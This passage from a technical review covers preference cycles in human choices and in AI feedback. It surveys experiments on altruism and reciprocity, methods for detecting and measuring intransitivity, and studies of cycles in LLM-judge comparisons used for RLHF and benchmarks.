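*A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity* (Segal and Sobel, 2008) uses a more general version of this model. It assumes that a player has a complete and transitive ranking of her own strategies in each context, meaning each way she might expect everyone to play. She scores each strategy by her own payoff plus *a* times her opponent's, where the weight *a* depends on the context. The weight can be negative, in which case she will give up some of her own payoff to harm an opponent who has been unkind.

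Segal and Sobel then ask when a rises with the niceness of the opponent's behaviour. Suppose a player would give up 2 units so that her opponent gains 10. Then −2 + 10a is at least 0, so a is at least 0.2. If she repays kindness, she must also accept this trade when her opponent acts more nicely. Segal and Sobel prove that if a player's choices always follow this pattern and determine a uniquely, then a is higher exactly when the opponent is nicer. They leave open what counts as nice. A developer who wants a reciprocal agent would have to decide that and make sure the record includes the relevant behaviour.

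In RLHF, this history naturally belongs in the prompt. A reward model normally scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to favour generosity after help if the prompt describes the help. It cannot learn this if the help took place in an earlier conversation that the prompt leaves out.

The same remedy doesn't work for the threshold rule, where the record is missing the other option in the pair. History is fixed before the choice and is the same for both options, but the alternative changes from one comparison to the next. A standard reward model scores one output at a time, so it can't take the alternative into account.

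### When each agent decides its own part

An agent might care about what others want instead of what they receive. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) describes a decision-maker by a function that takes another person's preferences as input and returns the decision-maker's own. For example, a conformist always adopts the other person's preferences, and a contrarian always reverses them.

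They prove that one natural definition of altruism is equivalent to the Pareto principle, under which an altruist follows her own core preferences whenever they agree with the other person's. This principle does not prevent cycles. An agent that follows the threshold rule always picks an outcome that is better for both parties when there is one, but its choices still cycle. Dziewulski and Woźny avoid cycles by requiring the function's output to be complete and transitive.

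Their theory covers only one-way influence, and they leave the two-way case for future research. Two-way influence causes problems when, for example, a conformist and a contrarian respond to each other. If the conformist prefers x to y, the contrarian must prefer y to x, but then the conformist must also prefer y to x. Their preferences can be consistent only if both are indifferent between all options.

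A related case goes back to the philosopher Allan Gibbard and his paper *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). In one version, two colleagues each wear a white or a blue shirt. Mia wants their shirts to match, and Dan wants them to differ. It seems reasonable to let each of them decide the colour of their own shirt. Writing Mia's shirt first, this gives four comparisons:

- Mia decides between (white, white) and (blue, white), and picks (white, white).
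- Dan decides between (blue, white) and (blue, blue), and picks (blue, white).
- Mia decides between (blue, blue) and (white, blue), and picks (blue, blue).
- Dan decides between (white, blue) and (white, white), and picks (white, blue).

Together they form a four-step cycle:

(white, white) ≻ (blue, white) ≻ (blue, blue) ≻ (white, blue) ≻ (white, white).

The cycle comes from the rule about who decides, because the decision passes from one person to the other depending on which pair is being compared. Neither person's own preferences are cyclic. Mia ranks the two matching outcomes above the other two, and Dan does the opposite. The cycle also depends on their wishes being conditional. If Mia wanted a white shirt whatever Dan wore, and Dan wanted a blue one whatever Mia wore, the same rule would put (white, blue) at the top and (blue, white) at the bottom, with no cycle.

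Karni (1976) writes in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* that the economist Amartya Sen pointed out an apparent conflict between the principle of liberalism and the principle that society should respect unanimous preferences. Gibbard responded with a reformulated system of individual rights that avoids the conflict.

The same structure could arise when an AI assistant writes a joint document for two people and lets each of them judge the changes to their own section. If one wants the two sections to have the same tone and the other wants a contrast, comparisons of whole drafts will form a cycle. A developer who checks only triples of drafts will miss it. Liu and colleagues' proof that every longer cycle contains a three-way cycle assumes that every pair has a winner, but some pairs here have none. In the shirt example, nobody decides between (white, white) and (blue,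 blue), and Mia and Dan are both indifferent between them. The same is true of the two outcomes in which the shirts differ. Any three of the four outcomes include one of these undecided pairs, so no three of them form a cycle.

### Are people's altruistic choices consistent?

If a simple formula poorly describes how people treat each other, a developer who trains a system on their choices might expect many cycles. In 2002, Andreoni and Miller tested how well such a formula fits, using the dictator game, in which one person divides money between herself and a stranger. Xue and Ohtsubo (2020) describe Andreoni and Miller's method and repeat it with Japanese students in *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game*.

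Participants divided tokens in up to 11 games, and the value of a token varied. In one of the Japanese games, a participant had 150 tokens, each worth 1 yen if she kept it and 2 yen if she gave it to a stranger. In another, these values were reversed. Suppose she keeps everything in the first game. The payoffs are (150, 0), with hers listed first. She could have chosen (75, 150), which is better for her than (0, 150) and no worse for the stranger. If she likes having more money herself, she must prefer (150, 0) to (0, 150). Now suppose she gives everything away in the second game. The payoffs are (0, 150), but she could have chosen (150, 75). If she also likes the stranger to have more, this choice implies that she prefers (0, 150) to (150, 0), which contradicts her preference in the first game.

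The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this test to chains of any length. Roughly, a person violates it if her choices imply that x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and so on, until the chain returns to x with at least one strict preference. Her choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function could explain them. Researchers call a violation severe if it remains after they allow a margin of 5% of the budget.

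| Study | Participants | At least one violation | Severe violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 176 | 18 (10%) | 3 |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, small stakes | 78 | 12 (15%) | 2 |
| Xue and Ohtsubo, larger stakes | 58 | 11 (19%) | 5 |

When Andreoni and Miller simulated people choosing at random, each committed about 17 violations. The Japanese participants averaged 0.5 with small stakes and 1.5 with larger ones. Most were not simply selfish. In the small-stakes study, 73% made choices that came closest to equalizing the two payoffs, and only 16% made choices that came closest to pure self-interest.

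These results count against the idea that concern for others is chaotic, but cycles had little opportunity to appear in the games. Participants chose from a range of divisions and never compared two fixed outcomes, which is the kind of choice where the threshold rule produces cycles. Their partners were anonymous and had done nothing to help or harm them, so reciprocity could not affect their choices. As Xue and Ohtsubo point out, a simple habit such as splitting equally would also pass the test.

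Reciprocity appears in experiments on conditional cooperation. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) used eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A conditional cooperator is a second player who cooperates if the first player cooperated and defects if the first player defected. Among the 249 people who finished, more than 70% changed their strategy at least once, and only 10% to 13% cooperated conditionally in every game.

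Such switching looks inconsistent, but a fixed formula predicts it. In one game, mutual cooperation pays 500 each. A second player who defects on a cooperator gets 600 and leaves the other with 90, so she gains 100 and the other loses 410. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, she cooperates if β is greater than

gain / (gain + loss) = 100/510, or about 0.20.

In another game, defecting pays 800 instead of 600, and the threshold rises to 300/710, or about 0.42. Someone with β = 0.3 would cooperate in the first game and defect in the second without changing her preferences.

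People cooperated less when defecting paid them more. They also tended to cooperate more when defecting lowered the other player's payoff more, although this effect was not always statistically significant. A person following the threshold rule would respond only to the difference in her own payoffs, so the rule is unlikely to explain most of the switching.

Some participants did the opposite of what was expected and cooperated only when the gain from defecting was larger. To separate such noise from real concern for others, Baader and colleagues had 97 second players each respond to cooperation in 64 games. For 66% of them, the estimated weight on the other player's payoff was positive and statistically significant. A stable weight plus some random error therefore seems to describe most people fairly well. But the researchers fitted a model that cannot produce cycles and didn't look for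 cycles directly, so some of what the model treats as error might be cyclic.

In *Testing the Framework of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Levati, Nicholas and Rai (2011) reported more evidence against the standard formulas. They asked 480 students in Jena to rank five ways of dividing money with another student. In the basic version, the amounts to self and other were (20, 0), (18, 2), (16, 4), (13, 7) and (11, 9). The main theories imply that each student's ranking has a single peak, meaning that she has a favourite division and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Outcomes A, B and C from the threshold example also lie on a straight line, so a single peak means that B cannot come last.

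About 75% of the students gave single-peaked rankings, compared with the 13% to 33% expected by chance, depending on the version of the game. The share was 84% among students who appeared purely selfish and 68% among the rest. In one version, 79% of rankings were single-peaked, but only 54% were when an even split of (10, 10) replaced (11, 9).

Levati and colleagues suggest that some students used two criteria in turn. A student might put the most generous division first and then rank the others by how much she would keep, which gives (11, 9) ≻ (20, 0) ≻ (18, 2) ≻ (16, 4) ≻ (13, 7). The payment method is another possible explanation. A student's first choice had a 50% chance of being carried out and her second a 30% chance, so she might have listed a generous division and then a selfish one as a compromise. Levati and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect of the even split.

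None of these students could show a cycle, because each had to give a complete ranking. Their rankings are more relevant to cycles in majority preferences. If all the rankings had a single peak along the same line, majority preferences could not form a cycle, for the same reason as with short, medium and long answers. A quarter of the rankings did not fit this pattern, so this reasoning does not rule out a cycle, though there may not be one.

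### Several influences in one person

If people do switch between criteria, a cycle can arise without any threshold. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that a person's preferences come mostly from social influences, such as the expectations of her family, her profession and her friends. In their model, the situation determines which influence guides a choice. They give the example of someone planning a holiday:

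- Her health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains.
- Her adventurous side prefers the mountains to a trip to a foreign city.
- Her intellectual side prefers the city to the beach.

Leibo and colleagues compare this to a Condorcet cycle inside one person. In a majority vote, however, all three sides would count in every pairwise choice, whereas here the options on offer bring one side to mind, and it alone determines the choice. The holiday cycle is therefore closer to the threshold rule and to Gibbard's case, in which the pair also determines whose wishes or which consideration counts.

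Leibo and colleagues argue that influences such as health, adventure and learning have no common scale. If they had one, the person could give each destination points for all three and add them up, and the cycle would disappear. They describe someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club. The club may encourage her to choose smoky whisky, while the group has no view about which whisky is better. Neither set of expectations determines how many points it should get relative to the other, and in practice people follow one in some settings and the other elsewhere.

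The objection is stronger when the developer writes the goal. A formula such as Fehr and Schmidt's works because both payoffs are in money, and a developer can choose an exchange rate between them even if no rate is obviously right. A developer who learns the goal from human choices can't simply choose a rate, because those choices may not reflect a stable one. However, Leibo and colleagues offer a theory and a hypothetical example, and they don't measure how often real people choose without a stable rate.

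### Letting metrics vote

There is little direct evidence on AI training. The experiments above involved people dividing money, so they don't show how often annotators or LLM judges give cyclic answers when they apply a conditional instruction, or how an agent behaves after training on those answers. The closest AI evidence here comes from ranking finished models, where developers also have to combine conflicting goals.

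Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied a benchmark that tests language models on 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world history. It records how accurate each model is, how long it takes and how much text it writes. The researchers treated each metric as a voter, so that one model beats another if it does better on most metrics. On formal logic, three older models had these results:

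| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That number makes cycles sound more common than they are. The researchers searched many combinations of three models and three metrics, and counted a subject if even one combination produced a cycle. In a broader test, they formed almost 200,000 cases from different sets of models and metrics, and about 94% had no cycle. Many of these cases included several nearly identical measures of accuracy, which tend to agree. When the three metrics were accuracy, time and length, 81% of cases had no cycle. Cycles also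 became more common as the number of models grew. With three metrics, 98% of cases with three models had no cycle, compared with 80% of cases with nine.

A developer would create the same problem by telling an LLM judge to pick whichever answer wins on most criteria, such as usefulness to the user, fairness to others and brevity. Averaging each option's rank across the criteria avoids cycles but makes the result depend on which other options are present. In the benchmark, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 on world history, but the order flipped when the researchers added Llama 2, a model less accurate than either. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects. Adding up the raw scores with fixed weights avoids both problems, but the developer then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for each second of waiting saved.

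## How are cycles detected and measured?

To look for cycles, a developer can draw each output as a point and each comparison as an arrow from the winner to the loser. A preference cycle is then a loop of arrows, which is easy to check for. The developer removes any output that has no defeats, along with its arrows, and repeats this with the outputs that remain. If this removes every output, the order of removal is a ranking that agrees with every comparison. If it stops earlier, every remaining output has lost to another remaining output. Moving from each loser to an output that beat it eventually leads back to an output already visited, which completes a loop.

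If annotators compared a pair several times, the majority preference sets the arrow's direction, and a tie gets no arrow. A 51% majority therefore produces the same arrow as a 99% majority.

### Counting cycles

The simplest measure is the share of cyclic triples: of all the sets of three outputs in which every pair has a winner, how many form a cycle? Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give a shortcut that goes back to Kendall and Smith in 1940. If every pair among n outputs has a winner, the number of cyclic triples is

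n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × the sum of (wins − losses)² over all outputs.

Suppose the comparisons among four outputs follow the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, except that D beats A. Then A and B each have two wins and one loss, and C and D each have one win and two losses. The formula gives 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 cyclic triples out of four. These are {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure for LLM judges, the cycle incidence rate, which is the share of prompts for which the judge's comparisons contain at least one cycle.

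Both measures need a baseline. If a judge tosses a coin for every pair, 1/4 of triples will be cyclic on average. Biologists use the same baseline. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* tested whether female fish choose transitively among three males more often than the 3/4 of the time expected by chance.

Four outputs form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of picks. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* explains that each ranking matches exactly one complete set of picks without a cycle. Four outputs can be ranked in 24 ways, so 24 of the sets have no cycle and the other 40, or 62.5%, contain one.

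| Outputs | Possible sets of picks | Without a cycle | Cycle incidence under coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 98% |

As the number of outputs grows, the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1/4, but the incidence rate rises quickly. It therefore makes little sense to compare incidence rates for groups of different sizes, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues standardise on four answers per prompt. A single tie among the six pairs lowers the coin-flip baseline from 62.5% to about 44%. About 8% of the comparisons in their main analysis were ties, which would put the baseline at about 53% if they fell at random. A judge that declares more ties will tend to have fewer cycles even if its judgement is no better.

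Producing fewer cycles than coin flips is also a very easy standard to meet. Suppose a judge has a real ranking of four outputs but errs on each pair with probability 10%, independently. Only 9% of triples will be cyclic, but about 25% of prompts will have at least one cycle. An error rate of 2% still produces cycles for about 6% of prompts, within the 5% to 9% range that Liu, Zhang and colleagues report for leading LLM judges.

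Neither measure detects every error. If a judge reverses two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking, the result is another ranking with no cycle. A single reversal creates a cycle only when the two outputs are further apart in the ranking. A judge that always prefers the longer answer may produce no cycles and still be wrong much of the time.

### The fewest comparisons to drop

In the example where D beats A, half of the triples are cyclic, but dropping that one comparison leaves a perfect ranking. The minimum feedback arc set ("arc" means arrow) is the smallest set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycles. Its size measures how far the data are from a ranking. Finding it is equivalent to finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which social choice theorists call the Kemeny ranking.

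Counting the fewest comparisons that must be dropped to remove every cycle adds little for small groups. When every pair among four outputs has a winner, dropping one comparison is always enough, so the count only shows whether there is a cycle. The count is more informative for larger groups, such as a leaderboard of 50 chatbots, because it can help distinguish one surprising result from widespread disagreement, both of which could produce many cyclic triples.

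The smallest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle may not be unique. In a three-way cycle, dropping any one of the three comparisons is enough, so this measure cannot show which one was a mistake. A developer can instead minimise the total margin of the dropped comparisons, which favours keeping the clearest majorities.

The simplest way to find the set of comparisons to drop is to try every ranking, but 10 outputs have about 3.6 million rankings and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Faster methods exist, but the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that computer scientists have found difficult. The problem is hard partly because cycles overlap. The best comparison to drop from one cycle may not be the best once the others are taken into account, so fixing cycles one at a time doesn't work.

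For eight outputs, a computer can check all 40,320 rankings. For larger groups, developers can use a shortcut that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It puts unbeaten outputs at the front and outputs without a win at the back. When neither kind remains, it places the output with the most wins minus losses next. The shortcut may drop more comparisons than necessary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use it to clean up a judge's comparisons before training.

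### Splitting margins into scores and circulation

Counting arrows ignores the size of each majority. Jiang and colleagues account for it with a method called Hodge decomposition, which splits the majority margins into a part that comes from differences between the options' scores and a part that runs in cycles.

Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 1, where the margins might be differences in average ratings. If the margins came entirely from differences in scores, they would add up to zero around the loop, just as the ups and downs cancel on a walk that ends where it started. Here they add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which no set of scores can produce. The decomposition divides this total evenly among the three pairs, 2 for each, and attributes the rest of each margin to scores.

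| Pair | Observed margin | From scores | Circulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The middle column comes from scores of 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. These scores are the least-squares fit, meaning that no other scores leave a smaller sum of squared errors. The squared margins add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The scores account for 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 of this total and the circulating part for 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so about 86% of it is cyclic.

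Margins can have a circulating part even when the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B by 5, B beats C by 5, and A beats C by 1, the ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C. But the margins around the loop add up to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so 3 per pair circulates, and the cyclic share of the total squared margin is 27/51. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, therefore distinguish cyclicality, a property of the margins, from intransitivity, a property of the resulting preferences. For three options, it can be shown algebraically that a cyclic share below 1/3 rules out a cycle and a share above 2/3 guarantees one. With a share between these values, there may or may not be a cycle.

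The margins can also be log odds, log(P(A≻B)/P(B≻A)). Bradley–Terry rewards then fit perfectly if and only if the circulating part of the margins is zero. When A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, every margin is about 0.41, and the circulating part accounts for a ninth of the total squared margin. This is why no Bradley–Terry rewards could match these probabilities in the earlier example, even though the preferences were transitive.

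With more options, the decomposition can also show where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine a group of gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Most of the circulation is then in small loops among similar items. If comparisons of AI answers showed the same pattern, a developer could trust the ranking to separate good answers from bad ones but not to order the good ones.

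Some loops contain no three outcomes that have all been compared with one another. In Gibbard's shirt example, four outcomes form a ring and nobody decides between opposite ones, so counting cyclic triples does not detect the loop. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of circulation harmonic, and their method measures it separately. It can exist only if some comparisons are missing.

The calculation is a least-squares regression, which is fast even for large datasets. Jiang and colleagues describe the residual, the part of the data that the ranking doesn't fit, as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Real data almost always leave some residual, so a developer also needs to know how much to expect by chance.

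### Could chance explain the circulation?

Suppose individual ratings of the margin between two outputs vary with a standard deviation of 3. With one rating per pair, the total around a loop of three outputs has a standard deviation of 3 × √3, or about 5.2, so a total of 6 would be unremarkable. With ten ratings per pair, the standard deviation falls to about 1.6. If the true margins were differences between scores, a total at least as far from zero as 6 would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 datasets.

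Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, extend this reasoning to many options. They fit a score to each option and add up the squared differences between the observed and fitted average margins, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. They then simulate how large this sum would be if scores plus independent errors of equal variance had produced the data.

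In one simulation, they compared each pair of 30 options ten times and included two overlapping cycles. Their test detected the presence of cycles 82% of the time. A test based on counting cyclic triples did so only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Thirty options have 4,060 triples, so two real cycles are hard to distinguish from those that arise by chance, and the count doesn't use the margins.

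They also applied the test to nine seasons of NBA basketball. In every season, they rejected the hypothesis that the margins fit a single strength score for each team, although only narrowly in 2023–24. This does not show that teams beat each other in stable cycles, because margins can fail to fit any such scores without forming a cycle. The model also assumes that each team's strength stays the same all season, which injuries and trades make unlikely.

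### Testing repeated choices

When the data show which option people picked but not how strongly they preferred it, researchers need repeated answers to the same questions and a theory of why the answers vary.

| Test | Assumptions | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | One fixed ranking, with errors less than half the time on every pair | Many answers for every pair |
| Triangle inequality | A transitive ranking that may change from one answer to the next, with no errors | Many answers for every pair |
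| True-and-error model | Preferences that stay fixed within a session and may be cyclic, with independent errors | At least two answers for every pair in each session |
| One noisy ranking | Win probabilities that depend only on the gap between two options' scores | Many answers for almost every pair among many options |

Studies typically repeat each pair about 15 or 20 times. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with a particular brain injury, used 15 choices for each of ten pairs, which is the number of pairs that five options produce. With five or fewer options, the triangle inequality is a complete test of whether some mixture of rankings could have produced the choice probabilities. With more options, a complete test requires further conditions.

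The choice of test can change the conclusion. A commentary by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the experiment in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Kalenscher et al., 2010), in which 30 people chose between gambles in ten pairs, 20 times per pair. The 2010 paper introduced an index of intransitivity that classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive. Brown and colleagues compared statistical models for each person. Models that allow cycles did best for only seven people, transitive models did best for 14, and the results for the other nine were inconclusive. For one person whose index was well above the cut-off, a mixture of transitive rankings fitted the choices clearly better than an unrestricted model did.

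A model can also pass a test because its choices are nearly random. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested 20 language models on gambles like Tversky's. They could read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking many times, though a model that reasons before it answers still needs repeated sampling because its answer depends on the reasoning. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, the models passed the triangle inequality more often. Song and colleagues attribute this to choices that were closer to coin flips.

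Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.9. These probabilities sum to 2.7, above the limit of 2. Quadrupling the temperature reduces each probability to about 0.63 and the sum to about 1.9, so the model passes, but it still has the same cycle and violates weak stochastic transitivity.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test whether any single noisy ranking could explain a model's choices. They first calculate each option's Borda score, which is its probability of winning against a randomly drawn rival. They then fit a curve that predicts an option's probability of winning from the gap between its Borda score and its rival's. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so the test does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they simulate 1,000 datasets from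 the curve and check whether the real data violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated data do.

Each violation is weighted by its size. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the violation is the amount by which A's chance of beating C falls below 60%. A 55% chance counts as 0.05 and a 40% chance as 0.20, but only the 40% case is a cycle, because C then beats A more often than not.

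Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare every pair among 50 options in each of four tasks. They showed each pair in both orders, because a model that favours the first option can produce a cycle among three equally good answers if each pair appears in only one order. In nearly all cases, they rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from a single ranking plus noise. The violations remained when they repeated the test with wording and order held fixed.

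Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are weaker evidence of cycles than they may seem. Suppose A is a chatbot answer, B is the same answer with one typo, and C is a different answer of similar quality. A judge might pick A over B 99% of the time, B over C 51% of the time, and A over C 52% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the judge to pick A over C at least 99% of the time, so these choices badly violate it. Yet the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C fits every majority, so there is no cycle. The rates differ so much because the judge finds similar answers easier to compare. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people violate the strong form, but little that they violate the weak form, which only requires A to be picked over C at least half the time.

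### Estimating the cyclic part

A test can reject transitivity without showing which options are responsible. To identify those options, Singh and Davidov (2024) model each average margin as a difference in scores plus the effects of a small number of three-way cycles, and they use the data to select which cycles to include.

The number of cycles must be kept small because different sets of cycles can produce the same margins. With four options, a circulation through B, C and D is identical to a certain combination of three circulations that all pass through A. Singh and Davidov prefer the explanation with the fewest cycles. They prove that their method recovers the right cycles with enough data and under suitable conditions, but acknowledge that the assumption of a simplest explanation generally cannot be tested directly.

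Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use a Bayesian model of wins and losses. They add a circulating part to the Bradley–Terry model's log odds and initially assume that it is mostly close to zero. The estimate can move away from zero where the data provide enough evidence. They can also include known features of each pair to estimate how much of the circulation those features explain.

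The method gives a range of plausible values for each part and a probability that the options can be ranked at all, meaning that weak stochastic transitivity holds. A developer might find a 70% chance that a ranking exists, which is more useful than learning only that the test failed to reject transitivity. If the evidence does not support a full ranking, the method can still sort the options into tiers. With few comparisons, though, the estimate of the circulating part depends heavily on the starting assumption that it is small.

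### What sparse comparisons hide

None of these methods can detect a cycle unless the compared pairs form a loop. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, but no other pairs. A developer can fit any margins perfectly by giving A any score, setting B's score to match the first margin, and continuing down the chain. This works even if the annotators' full preferences are highly cyclic. Singh and Davidov prove that their test statistic is always zero when the comparisons form a tree, which is a connected graph without loops.

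A dataset that contains some cycles can still miss most of them. If annotators compare each pair with an independent probability of 10%, they compare all three pairs in a given triple with probability 0.1³, or one in 1,000, so the dataset misses 99.9% of three-way cycles on average. A very large dataset may still contain enough complete triples to estimate how common cycles are, provided that annotators did not choose which pairs to compare, but the developer won't know where most of the cycles are.

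Cycles are easier to detect when researchers know which options to check. Singh and Davidov show that their overall test cannot detect cycles if the number of cyclic triples grows more slowly than the number of options, so they also developed a version for a small group of options suspected of forming cycles. In simulations with six suspected options and only a third of all pairs compared, this version detected the cycles 43% of the time among 30 options and 31% of the time among 200.

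A developer who wants to measure cycles should concentrate comparisons on a few prompts. One comparison on each of 60 prompts cannot reveal any cycle within a prompt. Sixty comparisons could instead cover every pair among four answers to each of ten prompts, which gives 40 complete triples to check.

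## How common are cycles in the feedback used today, and are they noise?

Most measurements of cycles in AI feedback concern LLM judges, because they now supply much of that feedback and are easy to test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 rely on pairwise comparisons by LLM judges. A judge can make all six comparisons among four answers within seconds and can repeat them a hundred times. Human datasets rarely contain every pair among three or more outputs, so counting human cycles would usually require new data. The rates below are for language models, and human annotators could be more or less consistent.

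### Cycles and near-ties in AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by win rate on 805 instructions. A judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. This takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair of chatbots, but it assumes that the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking.

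The researchers took existing answers from 20 chatbots and used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges. They read the judge's probability of picking each answer directly from the model. They called the judge four times for each pair of answers, twice in each order, and averaged the results.

Their hard measure is the share of instructions on which the judge's verdicts on three chatbots violate transitivity. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Their soft measure is the distance between each pair's observed win probability and the one the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs.

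The hard measure counts much more than cycles, since 12 of its 14 patterns of verdicts include a tie. For example, it counts a violation when the judge ties A with B and B with C but picks A over C, although the drinker who cannot taste one grain of sugar does the same thing. Xu and colleagues also report results without the tie range, so that any average above 0.5 is a win. Almost all the violations that remain are strict cycles.

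| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo: all violations | GPT-4-Turbo: no tie range | GPT-3.5-Turbo: all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo: no tie range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead, two similar | 6.0% | 1.24% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Two similar, one far behind | 4.0% | 0.99% | 22.9% | 1.86% |
| All three similar | 8.4% | 2.86% | 20.9% | 1.99% |

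With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, violations are most common when the three chatbots are about equally good, with or without the tie range. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the analysis to every set of three among the 20 chatbots.

They also conclude that the weaker judge is less transitive. This is true of their main figures but not of cycles. Without the tie range, GPT-3.5-Turbo has fewer violations than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four rows. Its soft score is about twice GPT-4-Turbo's in every row, so its probabilities fit a single set of scores less well. But most of its many hard violations come from near-ties. It tends to pick whichever answer is in a particular position, so averaging the two orders gives a result close to 0.5.

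### How much is position bias?

Position bias also accounts for most of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. When the three chatbots were similar, the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs on only 217 of the 805 instructions. Those 217 instructions produced one violation, while the other 588, where the order changed at least one verdict, produced 67. Without the tie range, the counts were 1 and 22.

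Xu and colleagues argue that position bias cannot fully explain the violations, since some occur even where order makes no difference. They suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when answers are close in quality. One case in 217 is weak evidence for this, though it may be right. Order might also matter more on instructions where the answers are hard to tell apart, and close answers would produce inconsistent verdicts anyway.

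When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before it answered, the number of instructions with no order effect rose from 217 to 301, but violations also rose, from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie range. If position bias were the only cause, reducing it should have reduced violations.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Cycles on single instructions mostly disappear when results are averaged across instructions. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 chatbots' overall win rates. A cycle did appear when they used a single call per pair with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

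The rankings still depended on the baseline. The researchers made 20 rankings, each with a different chatbot as the baseline, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in all of them. On average, 61% kept the same position between any two rankings.

Rankings can change with the baseline even without a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a contestant, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, although the two tied when compared directly. Some of the changes in ranking are probably due to chance, because several chatbots were within a percentage point or two of each other and 805 instructions are too few to order them reliably.

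Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removes the dependence on one baseline. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### The 5% to 9% figure

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured cycles in a setting closer to training. They had language models judge answers from RewardBench 2, a test set with four answers to each prompt, one marked as the best and three as rejected. The models compared all six pairs of answers for each prompt. Leading models produced at least one cycle on 5% to 9% of prompts, with GPT-5.2 at 5.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 8.2%.

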